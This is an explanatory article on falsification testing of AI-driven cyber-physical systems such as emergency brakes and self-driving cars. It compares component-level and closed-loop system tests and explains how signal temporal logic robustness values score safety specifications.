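# Testing whole AI-driven systems: searching for scenarios that violate a safety specification

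## What it means to test a whole system

System-level testing of an AI-driven machine means running the complete machine, usually in simulation, through many situations to find one in which it violates a stated safety requirement. Engineers use it on cars, aircraft, robots and other machines in which software controls a physical process, known as cyber-physical systems. Many of these now contain a neural network or another component trained on data instead of programmed by hand. Engineers can test such a component by itself, for example by giving a car's neural network images whose content they know and counting its errors, but the error count does not show whether the car will crash. The network may make an error that does not affect safety, and the car may crash even when the network makes none, for instance because the controller braked too late.

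Researchers call the search for a violation *falsification* because one failing case is enough to refute the claim that the system always meets its requirement.

### An emergency brake as the example

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses an automatic emergency brake as its running example. A camera photographs the road ahead, and a neural network labels each picture as containing an obstacle or not. A controller sets the brakes and the accelerator based on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The car's mechanics then determine how quickly it slows down.

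The camera, network, controller and car together form the *system under test*. The network is its *learned component*. The *environment* is everything outside the system that it senses or acts on, such as the road, the light and the vehicle in front. The boundary between system and environment is partly a matter of convenience. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, count only the network and the controller as the system and treat everything else, including the car's mechanics, as the environment. This doesn't change the test result, because the simulation has to run the system and environment together either way. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain why, using the requirement that the test vehicle must not hit pedestrians. This requirement concerns both the vehicle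 and the pedestrians, so nobody can check it on the vehicle alone.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. For the brake it might be that the car never comes within 2 metres of the obstacle. In signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, this reads

G[0,T] (‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2)

where x_ego and x_obs are the positions of the car and the obstacle, the double bars give the distance between them, and G[0,T] means "at every moment from 0 to T". The 2017 paper used 5 metres; the number is the engineers' choice. The formula contains no term for images or labels, which is a practical advantage. Nobody has an agreed formal definition of correct perception, whereas a minimum distance is easy to write down and to measure.

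To check the formula, engineers need a record of the run. A simulator uses the current inputs and the current state of the car and its surroundings to compute the state a short time later, and repeats this until the run ends. The resulting sequence of times, states and inputs is called the *trace*. If the distance drops below 2 metres anywhere in the trace, the run has violated the specification.

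The simulation runs in a *closed loop*, meaning that what the system does changes what it senses next. The label for one image affects whether the car brakes, braking changes the distance to the obstacle, and the distance changes the next image. One missed detection may be harmless if the network finds the obstacle a moment later, but several misses in a row at short range may cause a collision. A test on a fixed set of images cannot show this difference, because the images stay the same whatever the network outputs.

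A *concrete scenario* fixes everything the simulator needs to start: the car's initial speed, its initial distance from the obstacle, the look of the road, and the brightness. A concrete scenario whose trace violates the specification is a *counterexample*. For example, if a car approaches a parked van on a dim road and stops 1.5 metres behind it, the scenario is a counterexample even though nobody was hurt, because the specification requires a gap of at least 2 metres.

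### Changing an image and changing a situation

Most research on the weaknesses of neural networks has focused on a different search, the search for *adversarial examples*. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gives the wrong output. Given an image x and a network F, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the pixels δ, by some chosen measure of size, that makes the label F(x + δ) different from F(x), or makes it a particular label the attacker wants. A well-known shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then shifts every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. The search ends once the label changes, and it does not take speed, brakes or distance into account.

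Falsification uses a simulator of the whole system to search for an initial state and a sequence of inputs whose trace violates a specification. The search does not have to stay close to an original image, and a wrong label matters only if the car ends up too near the obstacle. Dreossi and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a driving simulator and a network they had trained to recognise cows on the road. The network labelled 95% of its test images correctly, but when it controlled the braking, they still found positions, orientations and colours of the obstacle for which the car hit it.

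Searching for such failures pixel by pixel, with the 2-metre requirement as the target, is possible in principle but infeasible because there are too many possible images. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1,800,000 values, three for each pixel, and each value can take 256 levels. That makes 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits, and a single run needs a new image for every camera frame. Almost all of these images are coloured noise that no camera on a road would record.

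The solution is to search over descriptions of the situation and have a program generate the images. For a desert road with one car on it, Dreossi and colleagues in 2017 described each scene with three numbers that set the car's sideways position, its distance, and the brightness of the image. A computer can cover the combinations of three numbers quite densely. However, the search can only find failures that the chosen numbers can describe, so it won't find any involving rain unless one of the numbers represents rain.

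### The loop

Nearly all falsification tools repeat the same five steps.

1. Choose a concrete scenario, which means a value for every number left open.
2. Simulate the whole system in that scenario.
3. Record the trace.
4. Score the trace against the specification. The usual score is the robustness value, which is positive if the requirement held and negative if it failed, and grows with the margin.
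5. Use the scores so far to choose the next scenario, and stop at the first violation or when the budget runs out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a small example. A simulated car with an automatic transmission must not go faster than 120 during its first 20 seconds. A scenario consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, each spread evenly over a 50-second run. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so it passes by a margin of 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second, which is a counterexample. The margin matters for step 5 because it measures how close the search is to a violation. With only a "pass", the first run would look the same as one in which the car never moved.

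Simulation takes up most of the testing time. Simulating a detailed model can take hours, so researchers compare tools by the number of simulations they need to find a counterexample.

### Proof, random driving and monitoring

Formal verification seeks a proof that the system is correct in every possible run, whereas a falsification tool that finds no violation has not proved the system correct, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A proof, however, requires a mathematical model of the system, and the difficulty grows quickly with the system's size. In their survey of methods for verifying learned robot controllers, Manganaris and colleagues found that methods supporting richer requirements typically scale less well and need stronger assumptions about the controller and its surroundings. Falsification needs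 only a simulator that accepts inputs and returns traces. It can treat everything inside as a black box, including parts whose suppliers do not reveal how the parts work. For systems of this kind, the 2017 paper on the emergency brake says, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness".

Random test driving, on a road or in a simulator, lacks step 5, because the next situation does not depend on the results so far. This is good enough when failures are common but very wasteful when they are rare. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools. One of its requirements is that the simulated car's engine stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds, and random inputs broke it after about eight simulations on average. Another is the speed limit of 120 from the example above, which random inputs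 did not break in any of ten trials, each with a budget of 1,500 simulations. Even full throttle throughout exceeds that limit by only 0.2, so the counterexamples make up a tiny part of the search space.

CRLFal, a tool that chooses its inputs by reinforcement learning, found a violation of the speed limit in all ten trials and needed about 31 simulations on average, although it searched a more restricted set of inputs. Guidance does not guarantee success, since three of the other guided tools in the competition found no violation in any trial.

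A runtime monitor checks the trace against the specification while the machine is in use, and can raise an alarm or hand control to a simpler backup. Engineers may well use the same formula for falsification, which searches for bad situations before the machine is in use rather than responding to them as they arise.

### From control systems to neural networks

Falsification comes from control engineering and predates the concern with neural networks. In 2010 Alexandre Donzé published Breach, a toolbox for simulating systems over ranges of parameters and computing robustness values. A year later Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented *S-TaLiRo*, a tool that ran the whole falsification loop on any model built in Simulink, the program in which many car and aircraft engineers design their controllers. Breach could not yet do this for arbitrary Simulink models, though the Verimag laboratory's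 page for it now lists falsification among its uses. In the 2011 demonstration, S-TaLiRo searched a model of a building with ten rooms and four heaters, and found starting temperatures and an input signal that let a room get too cold. If time ran out before the tool found a violation, it returned the simulation that came closest to one, which engineers could then inspect.

The heating model contained no learned component. In 2017 Dreossi and colleagues extended the method to systems with neural networks. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this for temporal-logic requirements in a closed loop. They still used Breach to search over the car's behaviour, and combined it with a separate analysis of the network.

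A year later, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia made the more general argument. They observed that work on adversarial examples mostly ignored the system around the network, and argued that researchers should use this system and its specification to decide which errors to look for. For example, a count of errors gives the same weight to two of their images of the braking scene. In one, the network missed a car that was too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it missed a car that was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to cause a violation.

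The paper makes four proposals. Testers should try changes to the input that could arise in the application, such as a car in a different position, before arbitrary changes to pixels. The analysis should determine whether an error by the network can lead to a violation of the system's specification. Developers should use that specification, and the counterexamples to it, when they train or retrain the network. The network should output its confidence along with its label, so that the rest of the system can take it into account and testers can concentrate on confident mistakes.

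In a later journal version under the same title, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi added that if a pixel-level change never leads to a system failure, a developer with limited resources could work on something else instead of making the network robust to that change.

Attackers don't have to limit themselves to natural changes. The 2018 paper accepts this and presents its proposal as a matter of priorities, with arbitrary changes still worth studying for security. I think the main difficulty is that the ranking of errors is only as good as the specification behind it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of testing methods, notes that people have to design these specifications by hand. For example, missing a car in the far distance is harmless under a 2-metre rule for an emergency brake, but it may not be if another manufacturer puts the same network into a car that overtakes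 on country roads.

Systems with learned components have since become common test subjects. The models in the 2026 competition include a magnet and a steam condenser controlled by neural networks, and one of its eight tools is a successor of S-TaLiRo. Learning is also used in the search itself. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model choose the next scenario in step 5, and it needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 specifications. On six of them, it typically found a counterexample at the first attempt, before it had any scores to learn from. Its prompt included the names of the signals, such as "throttle" and "speed", which a numerical optimiser cannot use.

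## How component tests and system tests disagree

*Component testing*, also called offline or open-loop testing, runs the learned component alone on fixed inputs. *System testing*, also called online or closed-loop testing, runs the whole system and checks the outcome against the specification. The two disagree when the component makes an error but the system still meets the specification, and when the system violates the specification without a large component error.

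### A late detection and a small steering error

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² has a braking distance of 400/16 = 25 m, which is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration. If its neural network detects an obstacle half a second late, the car covers 10 m before the brakes come on. If the obstacle was 80 m away, the car stops with 45 m to spare. If it was 30 m away, only 20 m remain when braking starts, and the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 20) ≈ 9 m/s, or about 32 km/h. Without the delay, the car would have stopped 5 m short.

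With 20 camera images per second, both cases contain ten missed detections, but they differ in how long the car can delay braking. To stop at least 2 m short of an obstacle d metres away, it can delay by at most (d − 27)/20 seconds. That is 2.65 seconds at 80 m, but only 0.15 seconds, or three images, at 30 m.

A system can also fail without a large error, which is easiest to see in a network that steers. Suppose a small error leaves the car pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane. At 20 m/s it then moves sideways by 20 × sin 1° ≈ 0.35 m each second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on either side, so it reaches the line in about two and a half seconds. If the wheels stay turned the wrong way, the angle grows and the car gets there sooner.

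Each image during those seconds shows the road from a slightly different position. If the network handles off-centre images well, it steers back and the first error doesn't matter. But if it learned from a careful human driver, its training data contained few such images, and its errors may grow as the car drifts. Recorded test images cannot reveal this, because the human driver, not the network, was steering the car that recorded them.

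Averaging the size of errors also hides their direction. If a network errs by one degree to the left and then one degree to the right, the errors largely cancel out on the road, whereas one-degree errors that are all to the left add up. The average size is one degree in both cases.

### Three steering networks in a simulator

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) ran both kinds of test on the same scenarios to find out how often they disagree. It used three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a public competition held by the education company Udacity. Each network takes images from a front camera and returns a steering angle. All three were trained on the same 33,808 images, recorded while a human drove.

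The researchers described scenarios with 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the weather and the presence of buildings, and ran them in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They chose 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of attribute values. For the component test, the simulator drove the route, calculated the correct steering angles from the shape of the road, and saved the images. The network predicted an angle for each image, and the researchers averaged the absolute difference between the predicted and correct angles over the scenario. For the system test, the network steered the car and the researchers recorded how far it strayed from the centre of its lane.

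To compare the results, they set a limit for each measure. They treated a distance of up to about 1 m from the centre as safe, then calculated the steering error that would produce the same distance. At 30 km/h a car travels 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time, and a heading error of about 2.5 degrees over that stretch moves it 1 m sideways. They therefore counted an average error of 2.5 degrees or more as large.

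| Network | Small error, car within 1 m | Small error, car strayed | Large error, car strayed | Large error, car within 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 36 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 23 | 1 |

The component and system tests disagreed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of these 152 disagreements, the car strayed although the component test had found only a small average error. The car strayed in 224 of the 270 runs overall. In one run the error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and smaller study by the same group, also found disagreement when it tested two of the networks in 50 scenarios, in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur.

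Large errors, on the other hand, almost always went with a violation, in 74 of 76 runs. The 2021 paper says "always", and the two exceptions are marginal. Their average errors were 2.6 and 2.7 degrees, and the cars stayed within the limit only because the road ended before they could drift further. The link between large errors and violations is weaker than it looks, though, because the cars strayed in 83% of all runs. About 63 of the 76 runs would have ended in a violation even if the size of the error had no bearing on the outcome.

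The limit of 2.5 degrees is also lenient. It is based on the slowest speed at which the simulated cars drove on normal roads, and at 72 km/h the same error would move a car about 2.4 m sideways in 2.7 seconds. A stricter limit would have caught some of the missed violations. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but leaves many disagreements, with the component test still giving more favorable results than the system test.

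These results are consistent with the late detection at 80 m being harmless. In this study, a large error means a large average error over a whole run. In a 30-second run with 20 images per second, a 25-degree error on a single image raises the average by only 0.04 degrees, so the study could not show whether isolated errors matter. These networks also control the steering directly, whereas the emergency brake has a separate controller between the network and the brakes.

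Since one simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes, the researchers also looked for conditions under which the component test alone would be enough. They used a learning program to find if-then rules that predicted agreement or disagreement from a scenario's attributes. They then ran more scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The whole project took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule for agreement was right more than 71% of the time. The best rule for disagreement, which applied to Autumn on curved roads, was right 95% of the time. The rules for the three networks had little in common, so a team with a fourth network could not simply reuse them.

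### A replication with a different result

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the 2020 conference version of this work and found far less disagreement between the two kinds of test. They had two main objections to the original design. First, it averaged the network's errors, so a car that drove well for a minute and badly for three seconds could have a small average error even if the network was badly wrong just before the car left the road. Second, it took the correct steering angles from the simulator's autopilot. The autopilot stayed in its lane, so its images differed from those the network received while drifting, and its steering angles were a poor standard for judging the network then.

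For their own experiment, they trained versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to steer a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track at about 5 km/h, and did the same in a simulated copy. They provoked failures by adding fog, blur and other disturbances to the images. For each failure, they measured the steering error only over the last three seconds (63 images) before the car left the road. They took the correct angle for each image from the most similar-looking image in the training data.

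Stocco and colleagues compared the two tests on 18 failing and 18 safe scenarios per network. In simulation, the tests agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. With the physical car, they agreed in 83% and 86%, respectively. The component test missed two of the 36 simulated failures, but it missed 20 when the researchers compared whole laps, as in the original study.

So the networks did make large errors shortly before most failures, and the first study's averages had probably hidden many of them. Stocco and colleagues conclude that early component testing can substantially reduce the risk of later failures. But their procedure still requires a system test, because it examines images from the network's own drive in the last three seconds before a failure. Engineers can identify those seconds only after the system has failed, and a dataset recorded in advance contains neither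 the failure nor those images.

The physical car also made harmless errors. In nine of the 36 safe scenarios, the network's average error was above the limit, yet the car stayed on the track. Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's four cases. In one, the network steered fully right in a bend where the human driver had steered moderately. In another, it began to turn left a few images before the human did. This type of component test counts only the human's angle as correct, although a range of angles would keep the car on the road.

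### Scores for end-to-end driving models

The same question arises for *end-to-end* driving models, in which one neural network plans the car's path for the next few seconds from camera images. The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took in the same recorded situation.

A network's prediction error is a poor guide to how well it drives. In a 2018 study in the driving simulator CARLA, Codevilla and colleagues found that two networks with similar prediction errors could differ greatly in how well they drove. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best displacement errors on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or the traffic.

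*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for recent models with their scores on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which a model drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator among traffic that reacts to it. For seven models, the rank correlation between displacement error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a better score. Seven models are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from chance. UniAD had the lowest displacement error but the second-worst driving score.

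A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, did much better. The model plans once from a recorded situation, and a program then moves the car along the planned path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, one crash can reduce the score for that situation to zero. For the eight models with results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive was 0.90.

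SafeDrive was one exception. It had the best results of the eight on NC, DAC and TTC and came third on NAVSIM overall, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to its caution, which they say leads to penalties for driving too slowly in a closed loop. Their own data do not fit this explanation well, because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt overtook SafeDrive on Bench2Drive although both had made less progress on NAVSIM, and the version of the Bench2Drive rules used for these scores reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Some of the changes in rank may be noise, since the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points from run to run.

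Wang and colleagues also suggest a more general reason why a four-second test cannot substitute for a whole route, which they call the snowball effect. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds lowers a model's progress score on NAVSIM by about 2%. On a full route, driving this way may make the car miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and eventually run out of time. They present this as a plausible mechanism, but their comparison of published scores cannot establish it. The recorded traffic is another limitation, because if the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle carries on as recorded, whereas in a closed loop it might brake hard or swerve.

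Even a correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score is of limited use for finding safety violations, because the score is not a safety specification. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits another vehicle but completes the route scores 60, which is more than the maximum of 50 for a car that stops halfway without hitting anything. NAVSIM's collision measure had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. A ranking of models also does not show which scenarios make the best model crash.

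Researchers have since tried to bring some of the closed loop into an open-loop test. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) introduced the method behind NAVSIM v2. Before testing, a program reconstructs each recorded scene in 3D and renders it from about a dozen other positions the car might reach within four seconds. The model plans first from the real images and then from each rendered view. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by a weighted average of the other plans' scores, with the most weight on the views closest to where the first plan ended. This tests whether the model can recover from a position the human driver was never in, as the drifting car in the steering example must.

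In a comparison of 83 planning programs, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage test. Computing it took 13 plans per scenario, while the closed-loop simulation took 80. The programs received the true positions of all objects instead of images, so the result applies to planning but not to perception. The closed-loop scores also came from a simulator, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that their method predicts driving on real roads.

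The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) places these benchmarks on a scale from open-loop to closed-loop testing. It classes the first NAVSIM as open-loop, NAVSIM v2 as closer to closed-loop, and Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop. It also describes AlpaSim, which closes the loop with photorealistic images generated by a neural network.

Closed-loop scores also have faults. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive's controller overrides the model and steers towards the next target point on the route. If a carmaker's own controller did this, the test should include it. But this controller belongs to the benchmark, so the score partly reflects a component that no real car would have.

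### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows how a component score can mislead developers, either by falling when planning is almost unaffected or by holding steady when planning gets much worse. They tested a planner that also maps the road, walkways and vehicles around the car, and measured how well this map overlapped with the true one. When they replaced real images with rendered images of the same scenes, the map score fell from 46.0 to 37.6, while the planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When they then shifted the car to other positions, the map score fell only to 36.9, but the planning score dropped to 44.2.

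A compromise between component and system tests is to keep the component test but weight each error by its effect on the car's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores an object detector by comparing the plan a planner makes from the detector's output with the plan it makes from the true objects. The more the plans differ, the worse the score. Online workers who judged different detection results for the same scene agreed with this metric significantly more often than with the usual detection metrics.

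*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) applies the idea to individual road users. It calculates how sensitive the car's plan is to each of them and requires more accurate detection of those that affect it most. Megvii, the detector in the experiment, scored lower under this stricter rule, which means that some of its errors involved road users that were likely to affect the car's plan.

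Such a metric would give the late detection from the start of this section little weight at 80 m and a great deal at 30 m. The weights depend on the planner, however. A planner that brakes early for distant obstacles would also react to the delay at 80 m. For this reason *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another metric of this type, advises testers to verify the planner first and compare scores only if they come from the same planner. A changed plan may also be safe, for example if the car moves slightly to one side to avoid an object that isn't there. When such a metric uses recorded scenes, it still misses errors that build up from one image to the next.

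### What component tests are good for

A component test is enough for some products. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a network that only warns the driver. Its output does not move the car, so its errors cannot change the next image or accumulate.

Where the network does control the car, component tests still have practical advantages, most obviously speed. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about half an hour of simulation per scenario, and a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model. A network can label thousands of stored images in a small fraction of that time, so developers can test every new version. Component test results are also almost perfectly repeatable, so a one-point change in the score means that the network has changed, whereas a one-point change on Bench2Drive could easily be chance.

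A component test also narrows down the fault. If a car hits a parked van, the cause could be the network, the controller or the brakes. If the network mislabels a stored photograph of a van, the fault is in the network, and Stocco and colleagues note that such tests can reveal problems in the training process or an imbalance in the training data. Engineers can also run component tests on photographs from real roads, so they don't need to build a simulator or worry about whether its images are realistic enough.

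Component scores may also be more informative to a developer comparing versions of one model than to a buyer comparing different products. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the self-driving company Waymo, which found that within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failure rate followed a regular mathematical relationship as data and computing power grew. The relationship did not hold across different designs.

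## Turning a safety requirement into a number

A system test needs a rule for deciding whether a run failed, and a search also needs a measure of how close each passing run came to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides both. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and a program computes the robustness value from the formula and the run's trace.

### The language and the score

The simplest STL formula is a *predicate*, a condition of the form h ≥ 0 on the recorded signals at one moment. For "the distance is at least 5 m", h is the distance minus 5, and for "the speed is at most 120", h is 120 minus the speed. The value of h is the margin by which the condition holds or, if h is negative, fails.

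Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with the temporal operators "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). Each temporal operator has a time window [a,b], counted in seconds from the moment the formula applies. Each of the six operators has a corresponding rule for the robustness value, written ρ.

| Formula | Holds when | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the condition is true at this moment | h |
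| not φ | φ fails | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment in the window | the smallest ρ(φ) in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at one moment in the window or more | the largest ρ(φ) in the window |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds at every moment before it | for each moment in the window, the smaller of ρ(ψ) at that moment and the lowest ρ(φ) before it; then the largest of these results |

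"If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its value is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).

The operators can be nested. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, give this formula for a car with an automatic transmission:

G[0,12] (speed > 45 → F[1,4] (rpm < 2700))

At every moment in the first 12 seconds, if the speed is above 45 m/s, the engine must be below 2,700 revolutions per minute (rpm) at some moment between one and four seconds later. This one-to-four-second window is measured separately from each moment in the first 12 seconds.

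Suppose a simulator records the distance to the car ahead once a second as 12, 7, 4 and 6 m. If the requirement is "always at least 5 m", the margins are 7, 2, −1 and 1 m. The smallest is −1 m, so the run violates the requirement by 1 m. If the requirement is "eventually at least 10 m", the margins are 2, −3, −6 and −4 m. The largest is 2 m, so the same run passes.

For "until", the program scores each moment as the possible end of the "until" and takes the largest score. Suppose the car must stay at least 5 m away until its speed is 1 m/s or less, and its speeds in the same four seconds were 9, 5, 2 and 0 m/s. The speed margins are −8, −4, −1 and 1. The first two moments score −8 and −4. The third scores −1 because the car is still too fast, and the fourth also scores −1 because the distance has already dropped to 4 m. The largest score is −1, so the run fails.

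A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero can mean either, since a distance of 5 m satisfies "at least 5" and violates "more than 5", but scores zero for both. When every predicate compares one signal with a constant, measurement errors smaller than the size of the robustness value can't change the result, because a minimum or maximum never changes by more than its inputs do. In the first example, the run would still fail if every recorded distance were wrong by half a metre. This guarantee covers only the recorded moments, so a drop to 3 m between two records wouldn't affect the score.

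The speed limit from the automatic transmission benchmark is G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). Its robustness value is the smallest value of 120 − speed in the first 20 seconds, which equals 120 minus the peak speed. For the two inputs described earlier, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report about +0.42 for the near miss and −0.21 for the counterexample. The car in the near miss also exceeds 120 shortly after the twentieth second, but the formula doesn't cover that part of the run.

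### Why a search needs more than pass or fail

A margin ranks passing runs that a pass/fail verdict would not distinguish, as the near miss in the speed-limit example showed. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes searches that try to lower this margin. Such a search can start from the input that produced the lowest margin, change it slightly, and keep the change if the margin falls.

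Falsification thus becomes a minimisation problem. The search looks for the scenario with the lowest robustness value and stops as soon as it finds a negative one. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) explains that no general algorithm can decide whether such a system satisfies its specification, so nobody can compute the lowest value exactly. The search can also get stuck at a scenario where every small change raises the robustness value, even though a violation exists elsewhere.

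### Where the score misleads

The minimum depends only on the worst moment. Under the 5-metre rule, a run with distances of 12, 7, 4 and 6 m scores −1, and so does a run with distances of 4, 4, 4 and 4 m, even though the car in the second run was too close throughout.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use averages instead. They first scale every signal to lie between −1 and 1. If an "always" requirement fails at any moment, its score is the average of the margins, with each positive margin counted as zero. If it holds throughout, they add 1 to each of the N margins, multiply the results, take the Nth root and subtract 1. The score therefore has the same sign as the standard value. With distances between 0 and 20 m, their scaling divides each margin by 20, so the first run scores −0.0125 and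 the second −0.05.

Mehdipour and colleagues designed this measure for controllers, which should keep a good margin all the time. In a search for violations, minimising the average can favour a run that stays further from a violation. Distances of 12, 7, 5.2 and 6 m come within 20 cm of a violation and score about 0.12, whereas a constant 6 m stays 1 m away but scores 0.05, so the search would pursue the second run.

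A milder remedy is to smooth the minimum. For margins a₁ to aₙ, a common approximation is

−(1/β) · ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₙ))

For the margins 7, 2, −1 and 1, this gives −1.17 when β is 1 and −1.00 when β is 5. Every moment now has at least a tiny effect on the score. The score also has a gradient, so if the simulator supplies gradients too, a program can calculate which small change to the input lowers the score fastest.

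Smoothing can give the score the wrong sign. If a car has 0.5 m to spare at each of four moments, the smoothed score with β = 1 is 0.5 − ln 4 ≈ −0.89, although the car never broke the rule. A larger β reduces the error but makes the function less smooth. According to *STLCG++* (2025), deep learning practitioners usually increase β during the optimisation, so that the approximation is most accurate at the end. A tester can also use the smoothed score for the search and recompute the exact value before reporting a counterexample.

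Quantities in different units cause another problem, which Zhang and colleagues call the scale problem. They consider a rule that the speed must be above 20 km/h whenever the engine is above 4,000 rpm. Its robustness value is the minimum over time of

max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

Suppose the engine is at 3,000 rpm and the speed is 60. The margins are 1,000 and 40, so the value is the larger, 1,000. If the car brakes to 25, it almost meets one of the two conditions for a violation, but the value is still 1,000. The speed has no effect until the engine is within a few dozen rpm of the limit. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise its margin to 60,000 and make the masking worse, although the car is the same. Zhang and colleagues note that most requirements in industry have this form, in which a trigger calls for a countermeasure.

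The obvious remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its signal before combining them. With ranges of 4,800 rpm and 120 km/h, the margins become 0.21 and 0.33. Braking to 25 km/h then lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.21, so braking now counts as progress in the search.

Scaling the final value instead can be misleading. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which a run scores 45 on a speed condition whose largest possible margin is 50. Dividing by 2,100, the largest possible margin of the engine condition in the same formula, gives 0.02, as if the run had barely passed. The paper divides by the range of the condition that determined the value, which gives 0.9. This makes scores comparable between runs, but the unscaled margins still decide which condition determines the score.

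Even when margins are well scaled, taking their minimum or maximum hides all but one of them. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) therefore keeps a separate robustness value for each requirement instead of joining the requirements with "and". One simulation provides all the values, and the search can target any of them, since violating one requirement violates the whole specification.

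Zhang and colleagues also keep the parts of a single formula separate. Their program treats the parts like slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round it picks one part, tries to lower that part's score, and records the improvement relative to that part's earlier scores. It picks the parts with the largest improvements more often, but still tries the others occasionally. Changing the units had almost no effect on the program's performance. Formulas with "or" need a more complicated version, because both parts must fail at the same moment to violate the formula.

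Finally, some formulas give the same score to nearly every run. If the requirement is that the car never goes above third gear, a run that stays in second gear scores +1 whether or not the transmission was about to shift up. The same can happen with a distance requirement. If every run starts with a gap of 6 m and the gap never falls below that, the 5-metre rule gives every run +1, however the car drives later.

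The remedy depends on the cause. For the gear, engineers can score a quantity that leads to the gear change, such as engine speed. For the gap, they can start the time window a few seconds into the run, or use an average that includes the later moments. For an event with a deadline, such as a warning light that must come on within four seconds, they can measure how early it came on. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such variants, including some that multiply the margin in space by the margin in time.

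### Where driving requirements come from

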